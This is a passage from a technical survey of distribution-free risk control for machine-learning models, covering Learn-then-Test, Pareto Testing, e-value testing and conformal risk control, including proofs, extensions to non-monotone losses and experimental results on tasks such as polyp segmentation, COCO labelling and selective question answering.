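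The list of candidates needs some thought. In this experiment, the outlier scores all lay between 0.890 and 0.899, so a grid of 1,000 values from 0 to 1 would have had only about nine useful thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues rescaled the scores by hand, and suggest using training data to do this instead.

Object detection was the hardest task, because the system has to find each object, outline it and name it. Three numbers control the output: the confidence needed to report an object, the score a pixel needs to be part of the outline, and the size of the set of possible labels. Each of them can affect all three risks. The first risk is the share of real objects that the system misses or mislabels. The second falls as the predicted outlines overlap more with the true ones. The third is the share of reported objects whose label set lacks the right answer. A reported object that does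 not exist counts as an error in the last two. (The paper gives the third tolerance as 0.25 in some places and 0.75 in another, where it apparently means the share that must be right.)

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested 6,250 candidate settings, comparing Bonferroni with a version of fixed-sequence testing that uses part of the data to choose the testing order. This version looks for settings with nearly equal p-values for the three risks, since such settings come close to all the tolerances together. Both methods controlled all three risks. From the approved settings, they selected first for the smallest label sets and only then for the other goals. The third risk therefore ended up close to its tolerance, while the first two were well below theirs.

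They also tried an older approach based on uniform bounds, which lie above the true risk at all settings at once. The VC bound for thresholds is an example. They derived a new bound with better constants, but it still did poorly. In one simulation, the true risk fell and then rose again across 1,000 settings from 0 to 1. With 5,000 examples and a tolerance of 20%, both Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing approved settings up to 0.56, while the uniform bound approved none. For false discovery rates, the bound stayed very conservative until the sample reached about 100,000. This is probably because it has to cover every possible setting, while the developer only needs to cover a finite list.

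### Finding a good order

With several thresholds to set, there is often no natural order for fixed-sequence testing. Pareto Testing, a method from Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, finds one by splitting the calibration data in two. The developer uses the first part to discard every setting that another setting beats on all the goals, including goals without a guarantee, such as reducing computation. The developer then sorts the remaining settings by their p-values on the first part and runs fixed-sequence testing on the second. The order doesn't depend on the second part, so the usual proof applies.

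They used Pareto Testing to speed up BERT, a language model with 12 layers, on five text classification tasks. Three thresholds determined how many words the model dropped, how early it stopped and how many of its attention heads (parallel components within a layer) it skipped. The risk was the share of examples that the full model got right and the faster one got wrong. Among 6,480 combinations of thresholds, Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by the other valid methods on every task, at tolerances from 2.5% to 20%. Sorting by p-values alone did worse because it did not account for differences in computation between settings of similar accuracy. Methods that skipped the correction for multiple tests exceeded the tolerance in more than the permitted 10% of runs.

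Splitting the data leaves the developer in the running example only 500 of the 1,000 examples for testing, which allows 38 errors, or 7.6%. That is stricter than the 8.4% allowed when the order is known in advance, but less strict than the 6.4% that Bonferroni allows with 1,000 candidates.

When a system works in stages, using that structure in the tests can reduce the data needed. In *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025) consider a search engine that first retrieves documents and then ranks them, with a threshold and a risk tolerance for each stage. They apply Bonferroni to the retrieval thresholds. For each one that passes, they test the ranking thresholds in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, at the same reduced level. With 100 thresholds per stage and 0-or-1 losses, each test in the running example would allow 69 errors,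 compared with 60 if the developer applied Bonferroni to all 10,000 pairs of thresholds. They also show that the average of each risk over calibration sets is at most its tolerance plus δ.

A tighter p-value could help too, but it has to be tight in the right place. Alvarez (2024), in *A distribution-free valid p-value for finite samples of bounded random variables*, replaces the factor e in Bentkus's bound with

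α(n−k) / (αn−k)

where k is the total calibration loss, rounded up. In the running example this factor is smaller than e when k is at most 65 and larger above that. Alvarez recommends the new p-value for fixed-sequence testing because the first settings in the order tend to have low losses. But those settings would usually pass anyway, and the search stops among settings close to the limit. There the new p-value is weaker, and would allow a total loss of 78 where Bentkus's allows 80.

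### Approving more settings with a weaker guarantee

Developers testing many candidate settings may be willing to accept a few bad ones among those they approve. They can then limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad settings among the approved ones. Farzaneh and Simeone describe this as a less conservative alternative to controlling the family-wise error rate.

However, the developer can then no longer safely choose whichever approved setting they prefer. A procedure that always approves 19 good settings and one bad one has a false discovery rate of 5%, but a developer who prefers the cheapest setting might choose the bad one every time.

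This limitation affects one of their examples, in which they look for a short prompt that makes a language model classify film reviews with an error rate of at most 20%. They have 100 candidate prompts and 2,000 labelled reviews, half for finding an order and half for testing. A second language model, GPT-4 Turbo, predicts which prompt in a pair is more likely to work. These predictions and the first half of the reviews determine a graph for the tests. Poor predictions can make the search less efficient but do not affect its validity. The method found shorter prompts than Pareto Testing while keeping the false discovery rate within 10%. But Farzaneh and Simeone then select the shortest approved prompt, and the guarantee on the average share of bad prompts among those approved does not limit the chance that this one is bad.

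### Testing while the data arrive

Ordinary Learn-then-Test evaluates every setting on the whole calibration set, which can take a lot of resources. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a wireless network, where a single evaluation may need a large simulation or a field trial. The developer would rather drop poor settings early and stop once a good one has passed. This is not valid with ordinary p-values, because checking them after every batch and stopping at the first success gives a bad setting many chances to pass.

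Adaptive Learn-then-Test solves the problem with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative random number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so by Markov's inequality it then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The money in the betting game of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas is an e-value. The developer plays one such game for each setting, trying to rule out a risk of α, and approves the setting once the money in its game reaches N/δ units. For a bad setting, the chance that the money ever gets that high is at most δ/N, so the union bound over N settings keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ.

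Because the guarantee covers all moments at once, the developer can check the results after every batch and stop at any time. The developer can also use earlier results to decide which settings to test next, and the money for any setting not being tested stays the same. The new examples must still be independent draws from the same source.

In the earlier betting example, where every loss is 4%, a single setting passes after 52 examples. With 1,000 candidates, the money must reach 20,000 units instead of 20, which takes 170 examples. The number of examples needed again grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The developer can use the remaining examples to test other settings or save the cost of labelling them.

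E-values also give the developer some freedom to choose δ after seeing the results, which p-values do not. The guarantee then limits an average score over runs. A run scores 1/δ, using the δ chosen in that run, if the developer approves a bad setting, and zero otherwise. The average score is at most 1. If δ is always 5%, each failure scores 20, so failures can occur in at most 5% of runs. If the developer chooses δ after seeing the results, a failure with a smaller δ scores higher, but no single failure probability describes the procedure.

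## Conformal risk control: a bound on the average loss

Conformal risk control bounds the average loss and has no confidence level. Procedures with a confidence level require an observed error rate below the tolerance, to guard against unlucky calibration sets. In the running example, the developer accepts a 10% error rate but can allow at most 84 errors in 1,000 under those procedures. With conformal risk control, the developer can allow 99. The method applies to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and published the final version in 2024.

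Split conformal prediction already gave a bound of this type for missed answers. Bates and colleagues noted in an appendix that it extends to any loss that is always 0 or 1. The developer scores each calibration example by the least cautious setting at which its loss is zero, then takes a quantile of the scores. This doesn't work for graded losses, because an example may have a loss of 40% at one setting, 15% at the next and zero at a third, and a single score can't represent all three.

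### The rule

Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples at setting λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. The developer chooses the least cautious setting with

(n/(n+1)) × R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

The left side is the average loss over the n calibration examples and the new example, which is given the largest possible loss, B. In the running example B is 1, so the calibration losses plus 1 can total at most 1,001 × 10% = 100.1. This leaves up to 99.1 for the calibration losses, an average of 9.91%. For graded losses, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows an average of only 8.0%. The new limit doesn't depend on how much the losses vary, so the developer doesn't have to choose between bounds.

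If the loss is 0 or 1, the rule allows 99 errors and is identical to split conformal prediction.

If no setting satisfies the condition, the developer uses the most cautious one, whose loss must be at most α on every example. For a prediction set, the most cautious setting returns the full list of answers. With a tolerance of 10%, the rule needs at least nine calibration examples, because with fewer the term B/(n+1) alone is above 10%. A high-probability guarantee at 95% confidence needs at least 29 examples.

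The size of B matters when some mistakes are much worse than others. In the MRI example, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100, B/(n+1) is about 0.1 with 1,000 scans, so the developer can't guarantee an average loss below that, even if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set. For losses without an upper limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest applying a transformation with a bounded range, such as the inverse tangent. The guarantee then covers the average transformed loss, which may be small even when rare, enormous losses make the original average large.

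### Why the average stays within the tolerance

The proof compares the chosen setting, λ̂, with one that the developer could choose only by knowing the new example's right answer.

1. Let λ′ be the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n+1 examples, including the new one, is at most α.
2. The new example's loss is at most B. Any setting that satisfies the rule therefore also keeps the average over all n+1 examples at or below α. It follows that λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′.
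3. Because the loss never rises with more caution, the new example's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.
4. The order of the n+1 examples has no effect on λ′. If we know which n+1 examples were drawn but not their order, exchangeability means that each of them is equally likely to be the new one. The expected loss of the new example at λ′ is then the average of the n+1 losses, which is at most α by step 1.
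5. This holds for every collection of n+1 examples, so it also holds on average over collections. Combined with step 3, it gives E[loss on the new example at λ̂] ≤ α.

The proof uses monotonicity only in step 3. If more caution could raise the loss, λ̂ could be more cautious than λ′ and still have a higher loss. The proof also requires the loss to be continuous from the right, so that the average is within the tolerance at λ′ itself and not just at settings above it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the argument into two steps, first showing that monotonicity makes the choice of setting stable and then that stability gives the bound. Other sources of stability could then replace monotonicity.

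Exchangeability is enough because the proof doesn't use Hoeffding's inequality or any other bound on how far an average deviates from its expectation.

### How much of the tolerance goes unused

A rule that always returned the full list of answers would also satisfy the guarantee, so it matters how close the average risk comes to α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that

E[loss on the new example at λ̂] ≥ α − 2B/(n+1)

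In the running example, the average risk is therefore between 9.8% and 10%. One of the two units of B in the gap is the worst-case loss that the rule assigns to the new example. The other arises because the average loss can fall in steps as the setting changes. A single example can cause a step of up to B/n, so the developer may have to stop a full step below the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues also construct a loss for which the gap comes arbitrarily close to 2B/(n+1), so no better general bound is possible. For 0-or-1 losses, the gap is at most B/(n+1).

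This lower bound needs more assumptions than the guarantee. The examples must be independent, the losses can't be negative, and the probability that an example's loss jumps at any setting fixed in advance must be zero. A developer who tries only ten thresholds, or whose model gives many examples the same score, may leave more of the tolerance unused.

The gap shrinks as 1/n, while the margin for a confidence level shrinks as 1/√n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.002 percentage points, but cuts the simple Hoeffding margin only from 3.9 to 0.39. With small samples, the lower bound can be useless. For 50 examples and a tolerance of 2%, the possible gap is 3.9 percentage points, which is larger than the tolerance.

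Angelopoulos and colleagues also compared the method with risk-controlling prediction sets on images of gut polyps, using 25 to 300 calibration images and a tolerance of 10%. Even with the older method's failure probability set to 50%, the average risk under conformal risk control was 50% closer to the tolerance. The comparison favours conformal risk control because the older method was designed to keep the risk below the tolerance on most calibration sets, rather than close to it on average.

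### What happens on a single calibration set

Without a failure probability δ, the developer has no assurance about the setting they deploy. For 0-or-1 losses, the developer can calculate exactly how much the true error rate varies. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes a deployment as a single draw from a beta distribution, one of a standard family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. If examples are independent and scores have no ties, the true error rate in the running example follows Beta(100, 901), which has a mean of 9.99% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points.

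| True error rate of the deployed setting | Share of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | 48% |
| Above 11% | 14% |
| Above 12% | 2% |

The error rate rarely exceeds the tolerance by much, which is probably why Angelopoulos and Bates call 1,000 calibration examples sufficient for most purposes. Small calibration sets are riskier. Ramos and colleagues calculate that with 30 examples and the same tolerance, the error rate exceeds 15% for about 15% of calibration sets and 20% for about 4%.

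No such formula exists for graded losses in general, because the spread depends on how much the losses vary. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, measured it on 10,000 random splits of the COCO photographs, each with 1,000 calibration images. The loss was the share of a photograph's object types missing from the model's list. Conformal risk control exceeded the tolerance in 43.8% of splits. Risk-controlling prediction sets with the simple Hoeffding bound never exceeded it, but their lists averaged 3.57 labels, compared with 2.93 for conformal risk control.

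In a simulation with only ten calibration examples and a tolerance of 40%, the risk exceeded the tolerance in 20.9% of trials. The rate was this low because the term B/(n+1), which is 9 percentage points for ten examples, brought the average risk down to 33.6%.

Snell and Griffiths see these results as a reason to restore the confidence level, and they do so within the same framework. They add B to the n calibration losses and give the resulting n+1 numbers random weights that sum to 1, with every combination of weights equally likely. Each weight averages 1/(n+1), so the average of the weighted sum equals the left side of the rule. Conformal risk control requires this average to be at most α, whereas Snell and Griffiths require the weighted sum itself to be at most α with 95% probability.

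On the COCO photographs, this stricter rule exceeded the tolerance in 5.1% of splits, and its lists averaged 3.04 labels. For 0-or-1 losses, its condition reduces to the binomial tail, so it allows 84 errors in the running example, as Vovk's method does. Snell and Griffiths interpret the 95% differently, as a probability given the observed losses. This interpretation holds for any prior belief about the distribution of losses.

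### Four experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on four tasks, each with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. The last column of the table gives α − 2/(n+1), the lowest average risk that their theory allows.

| Task | Calibration examples | Tolerance | Mean risk | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining gut polyps | 1,000 | 10% | 9.87% | 1.14 points | 9.80% |
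| Labels for COCO photographs | 4,000 | 10% | 9.96% | 0.52 points | 9.95% |
| ImageNet class tree | 30,000 | 5% | 4.99% | 0.11 points | 4.99% |
| Natural Questions | 2,500 | 30% | 29.96% | 1.50 points | 29.92% |

All four means lie between the lower bound and the tolerance. The standard deviations include some measurement noise.

The loss is the share of polyp pixels the model misses in the first task and the share of object types it misses in the second. The third task uses the ImageNet class tree and the loss from Bates and colleagues' experiment. The returned category was almost always a specific class rather than a broad one.

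Natural Questions is a collection of questions with accepted answers. For each question, the model took several hundred candidate answers from 100 Wikipedia passages, and the prediction set contained every candidate that the model scored at or above a threshold. The loss was 1 minus the best F1 score in the set. F1 measures word overlap by combining the share of the candidate's words that appear in the accepted answer with the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the candidate. One question asked who told the story of the prodigal son, and the accepted answer was "Jesus Christ". The candidate "jesus" has an F1 score of about 0.66, so a set with no better answer has a loss of about 0.34.

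Adding answers to a set can't lower its best score, so the loss is monotone. The guarantee applies only to the best score, so it doesn't limit how many answers in the set are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose the tolerance of 30% after checking by hand that it gave approximately correct answers.

### Several losses at once

A developer may want to limit several average losses, each with its own tolerance. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the rule to each loss separately and use the most cautious setting. Because the losses are monotone, the extra caution can't raise any of them, so every average stays within its tolerance. In the running example, a second type of error with a tolerance of 5% would also require that the calibration set contain at most 49 errors of that type. The method works even for infinitely many losses, without correcting the tolerances.

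Two other extensions change the loss but use the same argument. The first protects against small changes to the input, such as slightly altered pixels. The developer replaces each example's loss with the worst loss over all allowed changes, and this worst loss is still monotone.

The second covers losses that depend on two new examples, as when a system has to rank one item above another. The rule then averages the loss over pairs and assigns the worst possible loss to every pair with at least one new example. With 1,000 calibration examples, these pairs make up 0.4% of the total, so this worst-case allowance is about four times as large as the one for a single new example.

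### Limits on bad cases

To limit very bad results, a developer can control a quantile of the loss. Suppose a hospital wants the outline to miss more than a fifth of the polyp in at most 10% of new images. It can define a new loss that is 1 when more than a fifth is missing and 0 otherwise, and apply the rule to that loss. With 1,000 calibration images, at most 99 may exceed the one-fifth limit. The guarantee doesn't restrict how much of the polyp is missing in the images that exceed it.

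A limit on the average loss over the worst 10% of cases (the conditional value-at-risk) would restrict large losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their method could provide one. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can, by applying the rule to a transformed loss that Huang and colleagues later used for their high-probability version. For a level t chosen without the calibration data, this loss is t plus ten times any excess of the original loss over t. Its maximum is larger, which increases the term for the new example. If the original loss is at most 1 and t is 0.2, the transformed loss can reach 8.2, and the term grows from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points when n is 1,000.

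Unlike the version of Huang and colleagues, this guarantee still averages over calibration sets.

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on a battery that buys and sells electricity using a neural network's price forecasts. The setting scales the planned trades from zero to full size. As the trades get larger, the loss rises on days when trading loses money and falls on days when it is profitable. The ordinary rule doesn't allow this, but the transformed loss does if t is at least as large as any loss possible without trading, which is zero here. On a profitable day, the loss never exceeds zero, and therefore never exceeds t, so the transformed loss stays the same as the trades grow.

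They tried tails of 10%, 5% and 1% with three tolerances each, and the tail average met its target in every case. But the rule needs an upper limit on losses, and they took it from the largest losses in the training and validation data. The guarantee would fail if a future price spike caused a loss above that limit.

In the same paper, Yeh and colleagues show that calibrating a finished model can cause many false alarms. When they calibrated a pretrained polyp model to miss at most 1% of polyp pixels, it wrongly marked as many as 80% of the healthy pixels. To reduce these false alarms, they include the calibration rule in training. They split each small batch of training images in two, choose the threshold on one half, and measure the false alarms at that threshold on the other. They then adjust the model to lower that measure, taking into account how each adjustment would move the threshold.

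Calibrating again on fresh data after training preserves the guarantee. This training cut the false alarm rate by 23–42% on average across the tolerances tested, with the missed share still under control. For the battery, it raised profits by 7–23%.

### Spending the unused error budget

When the calibration set is small, the average risk can be well below the tolerance, which makes the predictions vaguer than they need to be. In October 2026, Bai and Ramdas partly corrected this in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*. Their method turns any valid rule into one that is never more cautious, whatever the calibration set, and is usually less cautious.

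Suppose we hold out each of n+1 examples in turn, apply the rule to the other n, and record the loss on the held-out example. A rule that ignores the order of the examples keeps the average loss at or below α for every exchangeable distribution if and only if these n+1 losses sum to at most (n+1)α for every possible collection of n+1 examples. If the sum were larger for some collection, shuffling that collection and treating the last example as the new one would give an exchangeable distribution with an average loss above α.

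The slack of that collection is (n+1)α minus the total. To use it, the developer adds each possible new example to the calibration set in turn and computes the slack of the resulting collection. The developer can then choose a less cautious setting, as long as the loss on each possible new example rises by at most 1/(n+1) of the slack of its collection. Each of the n+1 held-out losses in a collection then rises by at most 1/(n+1) of the collection's slack, so their total stays at or below (n+1)α.

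Bai and Ramdas consider a case with two calibration examples and a tolerance of 50%. The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1, and examples are either hard, with a loss of 1−λ, or easy, with half that loss. If both calibration examples are easy, the ordinary rule chooses λ = 1/2. This rule allows for a new loss of 1, although no loss exceeds 1−λ. Yeh and colleagues introduced the use of this smaller limit, which lowers the choice here to 1/4.

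Suppose the new example is hard. The held-out losses for this collection are 0.75, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.35 out of a budget of 1.5. Split evenly, the unused 0.15 is 0.05 per example, so λ can fall from 1/4 to 1/5. If the new example is easy, λ could fall to 0, so the hard case sets the limit. The new rule is also valid, so the developer can repeat the process, and the chosen λ approaches 1/8.

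In Adaptive Learn-then-Test's terms, the loss divided by α is an e-value, since it is never negative and averages at most 1. If its average is below 1, the developer can enlarge it and still have an e-value, and larger e-values permit less cautious settings. Bai and Ramdas call this step recertification. If the loss is a convex function of the setting and the setting varies continuously, repeating the step leads to a rule that no other valid rule improves on for every calibration set. This rule isn't unique, so the developer may still have to choose between rules that do better on different calibration sets.

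The experiment tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. Depending on its confidence, the system returned a single class, a group or all 100 classes. Calibration used only 50 images. The table shows averages over 300 random splits, before and after 500 rounds.

| Tolerance | Average risk before | Average risk after | Labels returned before | Labels returned after |
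|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22% | 1.81% | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| 5% | 4.05% | 4.80% | 33.0 | 30.1 |
| 10% | 9.05% | 9.88% | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| 15% | 14.21% | 14.95% | 10.8 | 8.9 |

At a tolerance of 15%, the predictions contained 17% fewer labels. A score that rewards predictions for being both correct and specific rose by only 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points.

The worst-case assumption can make prediction sets much larger than the tolerance requires. In a simpler system that used the same mix of broad and narrow predictions for every image, the ordinary rule at a tolerance of 2% had an average risk of only 0.04% and returned an average of 99.5 of the 100 labels. Using the smaller limit on the new example's loss raised the risk to 1.96% and cut the average to 78 labels, and recertification brought no further improvement.

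The method takes more computation than the ordinary rule because the developer has to recalibrate for every possible new example, and each further round multiplies the work. On CIFAR-100, 500 rounds took between 3 and 140 milliseconds per image, and the first 50 rounds gave at least 95% of the improvement. A developer who worries about unlucky calibration sets may not want the improvement, because it raises the average risk and leaves less room below the tolerance.

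With 1,000 examples and 0-or-1 losses, there is almost no slack to recover. If no scores are tied, holding out each of the 1,001 examples in turn gives exactly 100 errors. The limit is 100.1, so one more error would exceed it.

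## Conformal risk control when the loss is not monotone

The proof of conformal risk control requires that the loss never increase as the procedure becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample showing that the method can fail badly without this condition.

### Lucky settings

Suppose a developer has ten calibration examples, a tolerance of 10% and 10,000 candidate settings. A separate fair coin toss determines whether the loss is 0 or 1 for each example at each setting, except at the final, most cautious setting, where the loss is always zero. The rule adds 1 to the total loss and requires the result to be at most 11 × 10% = 1.1, so a setting passes only if it makes no errors on the ten examples. Each coin-toss setting passes with probability 1/1,024, so at least one of them almost certainly does, and the rule selects it. Its loss on a new example is another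 coin toss, so the average loss is about 50%, five times the tolerance.

The average can come as close to the maximum loss as we like. If each of m settings has an error rate of p and passes with probability q, the expected loss is

p × (1 − (1−q)^m)

As m grows, this approaches p. If the error rate is 90%, a given setting has a one in ten billion chance of getting all ten examples right. With 100 billion settings, the rule almost always finds such a setting, and the average loss is 90%.

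The proof for monotone losses compares the chosen setting λ̂ with λ′, the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all the examples, including the new one, is within the tolerance. Here λ′ is the first setting with at most one error in 11 examples. The new example's expected loss at λ′ is still low, about 8%, because the 12 possible patterns with at most one error are equally likely and the new example has an error in only one of them. λ̂ is also still at least as cautious as λ′. The proof fails at the next step, which requires the loss at λ̂ to be no larger than the loss at λ′. The new example helped determine λ′ but not λ̂, so its loss at λ̂ is an independent coin toss.

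More data can solve the problem. With 20 calibration examples, the rule allows one error, which a coin-toss setting achieves only about once in 50,000 tries, and the average loss falls to 9%. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that the number of examples needed in this construction grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. More examples are also needed as the settings' error rate gets closer to the tolerance, because settings that only slightly exceed it are harder to rule out.

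### Replacing each loss by its worst value

The first repair, also from Angelopoulos and colleagues, replaces each example's loss by the largest loss it has at that setting or any more cautious one:

L̃(λ) = sup{L(λ′) : λ′ ≥ λ}

This new loss never rises as caution increases and is never smaller than the original, so the developer can apply the ordinary rule to it and the average of the original loss will stay within the tolerance.

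The repair is often wasteful because different examples may have their worst loss at different settings. Suppose there are 100 settings and 1,000 examples. Each example has a loss of 1 at one setting and zero at the others, and each setting has ten examples with a loss of 1, so the average loss is 1% at every setting. After the repair, the average loss at the least cautious setting is 100%, because every example has a loss of 1 either there or at a more cautious setting. With a tolerance of 10%, the rule would reject 91 settings, although all 100 are safe.

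The repair fails for selective prediction. The developer wants an error rate of at most 10% among the questions that the model answers. This is equivalent to an average loss of at most 10% over all questions if a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a declined question 10%. The repair raises the loss of every right answer to 10%, because the model would decline that question at some stricter threshold. The average loss is then at least 10%, and the allowance for the new example pushes it above the limit. No threshold passes, so the model has to decline every question.

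### Searching from the cautious end

A milder repair averages the losses before taking the worst value. The developer starts at the most cautious setting and moves to less cautious ones while the average loss stays within the rule's limit. In the example with 100 settings, the search now reaches the least cautious one. In the coin-toss example, it almost always stops at the safe setting, because the next one is very unlikely to pass.

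Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that this search controls the average loss in the limit of infinitely many examples, but left open whether it does so in finite samples. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) used the search to decide which answers from two language models to accept, with a target error rate of 15%. Among accepted answers, the error rate was 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical multiple-choice questions. The system accepted 46% and 59% of answers respectively, 6 to 7 percentage points more than with a Hoeffding-based confidence bound.

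For 0-or-1 losses and independent examples, the reasoning behind fixed-sequence testing gives a guarantee for finite samples. Take any error rate r. In the running example, the search can end at a setting with a true error rate above r only if the first such setting in the order makes at most 99 errors. The probability of this is at most the binomial tail at r. Integrating over r bounds the average error rate:

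E[error rate at λ̂] ≤ ∫ P(at most 99 errors in 1,000, at a rate of r) dr = 100/1,001

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and the result is just under 10%. The argument requires a safe setting to fall back on if the first one fails, and it does not cover graded losses or examples that are only exchangeable.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that covers graded losses. The average loss is at most α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which any example's loss can change with the setting, and ε is how far the chosen setting moves, on average, when one calibration example is swapped for another. The paper also shows that the search alone does not, in general, guarantee an average loss of at most α.

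The search was tested on answers to medical questions, which a language model had split into separate claims. The system removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. For every tolerance tested, the average loss over 25 random splits was at or below that tolerance. The search also kept at least as many true claims as Learn-then-Test or the first repair, and often many more.

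### Stability in place of monotonicity

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, published in February 2026, Angelopoulos gives a more general condition based on stability. Let A be the procedure that chooses a setting from the n calibration examples. Let A* be a reference procedure that uses all n+1 examples, including the new one. Nobody can run A* in practice, but it is easier to analyze. A is β-stable relative to A* if

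E[average of Lᵢ(A(D₋ᵢ))] ≤ E[average of Lᵢ(A*(D))] + β

Here D is the full set of n+1 examples, D₋ᵢ is D without example i, and Lᵢ is the loss on example i. On the left, we hold out each example in turn, choose a setting using the others, and record the loss on the held-out example. On the right, we choose a single setting using all the examples and apply it to every one of them.

The proof takes three steps:

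1. Because the examples are exchangeable and their order does not affect A, each held-out example is equivalent to a new one. The left side is therefore the expected loss on a new example at the setting that A chooses.
2. By the same reasoning, the average on the right is the expected loss on the new example at the reference setting.
3. If the reference procedure keeps its expected loss at or below α − β, the expected loss under A is at most α.

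For a monotone loss, β is zero, because replacing an example's loss with the worst possible loss always gives a setting at least as cautious as the reference. In the coin-toss example with ten calibration examples, the held-out loss is 50% and the reference loss is about 8%, so β is about 42 percentage points.

Smooth losses can have a very small β. Removing one of 1,001 examples changes the average loss at any setting by at most 1/1,001. If the average crosses the tolerance with slope s, the crossing point moves by at most 1/(1,001 × s). If no single loss changes faster than K per unit of the setting, β is at most K/(1,001 × s). For example, with K = 5 and s = 0.5, the bound is about one percentage point. The average must also not come close to the tolerance at any less cautious setting, because removing one example could then make the choice jump to that setting, even if it is far away.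 These conditions are assumptions about the data, so the bound is not fully distribution-free.

For selective prediction, Angelopoulos proves that

β ≤ 2 × max(α, 1−α) × E[K] / (n+1)

where K is now the largest number of places that the threshold can move in the ranking of answers when one example is removed. If the threshold moves by at most five places on average, β is at most 0.9 percentage points in the running example. A model whose confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones well should have a small K, because its error rate then crosses the tolerance quickly as the threshold changes.

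In practice, the developer estimates β by resampling the calibration set with replacement and measuring the difference between the two sides of the definition, then runs the rule at α − β. There is no proof yet that this estimate is reliable, so the theorem's guarantee holds only if the estimated β is large enough.

Angelopoulos tested selective prediction on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated β was 0.6 percentage points. Over 100 random samples, accuracy on the images the model answered was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. With Learn-then-Test at a failure probability of 10%, the model answered fewer images and the results varied more.

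In the gut polyp experiment, the loss was the share of marked pixels that were not part of a polyp. With 500 calibration images, the estimated β was 0.007 percentage points, so the corrected and uncorrected rules gave almost identical results. A similar experiment chose the threshold with the best overlap between the predicted and true outlines, and its β was 0.0056 percentage points.

The theory also covers settings made up of several numbers. COMPAS scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and courts use its scores in bail decisions. Angelopoulos divided the scores by ten to get predicted rates of reoffending, then used regression on 1,000 of 6,787 records to add a correction for each of five groups (Black, white, Hispanic, male and female). The procedure controls the slope of the squared error with respect to each correction. When that slope is zero, the average prediction for the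 group equals its actual rate of reoffending. The estimated β was 0.0018, and the corrected predictions were close to unbiased for all five groups. The guarantee does not extend to combinations such as Black women, and predictions for them could still be biased.

### The price of choosing among m settings

In their April 2026 paper, Aldirawi and colleagues make no assumption about how the loss changes with the setting. Instead, they calculate how much the search over settings can itself raise the average loss. Their theorem requires m settings fixed in advance and examples that are independent, not just exchangeable. It also requires a fallback setting, used when nothing passes, whose true risk is at most α.

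Let Δ be the largest gap between the observed average loss and the true risk across the m settings. A setting that passes the rule has an observed average of at most α, so its true risk is at most α + Δ. If no setting passes, the developer uses the last one, whose risk is at most α. The average risk is therefore at most α + E[Δ].

For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give

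P(Δ ≥ t) ≤ 2m × e^(−2nt²)

The expected value of Δ is the integral of this probability over t. Up to t = √(ln(2m)/2n), the right-hand side is at least 1, so we can only use the fact that a probability is at most 1. Beyond that point it falls quickly, and integrating the rest gives the second term of the bound:

E[Δ] ≤ √(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n × ln(2m)))

With 1,000 examples and 100 settings, the two terms add 5.1 and 0.5 percentage points to a tolerance of 10%, so the average risk is at most 15.6%. With 1,000 settings, it is at most 16.6%. An earlier bound from Angelopoulos uses the same two tools and gives about 17.5% for 100 settings and 18.3% for 1,000.

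The main term is the margin from agnostic PAC learning, with m settings in place of |H| rules. For a monotone loss, the developer could try any number of thresholds without weakening the guarantee. Without monotonicity, the slack grows with m and shrinks only as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the rule's excess can be of order √(log m / n). In their construction, losses are independent and every setting except the last has a true risk slightly above α, so there is a substantial chance that one of these bad settings passes. In the running example, suppose 1,000 such settings each have an error rate of 12.5%. At least one of them almost always makes 99 errors or fewer, so the average risk is about 12.5%. With 100 settings, the same construction gives an average risk of about 11.5%. The lower bound applies to this rule, and another procedure might do better.

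For 0-or-1 losses, much of the gap between these figures and the upper bounds comes from using Hoeffding's inequality. Using the exact binomial tail instead lowers the upper bounds to about 12.7% for 100 settings and 13.4% for 1,000. The bound can also be tightened for graded losses that vary little. With 1,000 examples and 200 settings, the excess is at most 1.3 percentage points instead of 5.9 if every setting's losses have a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

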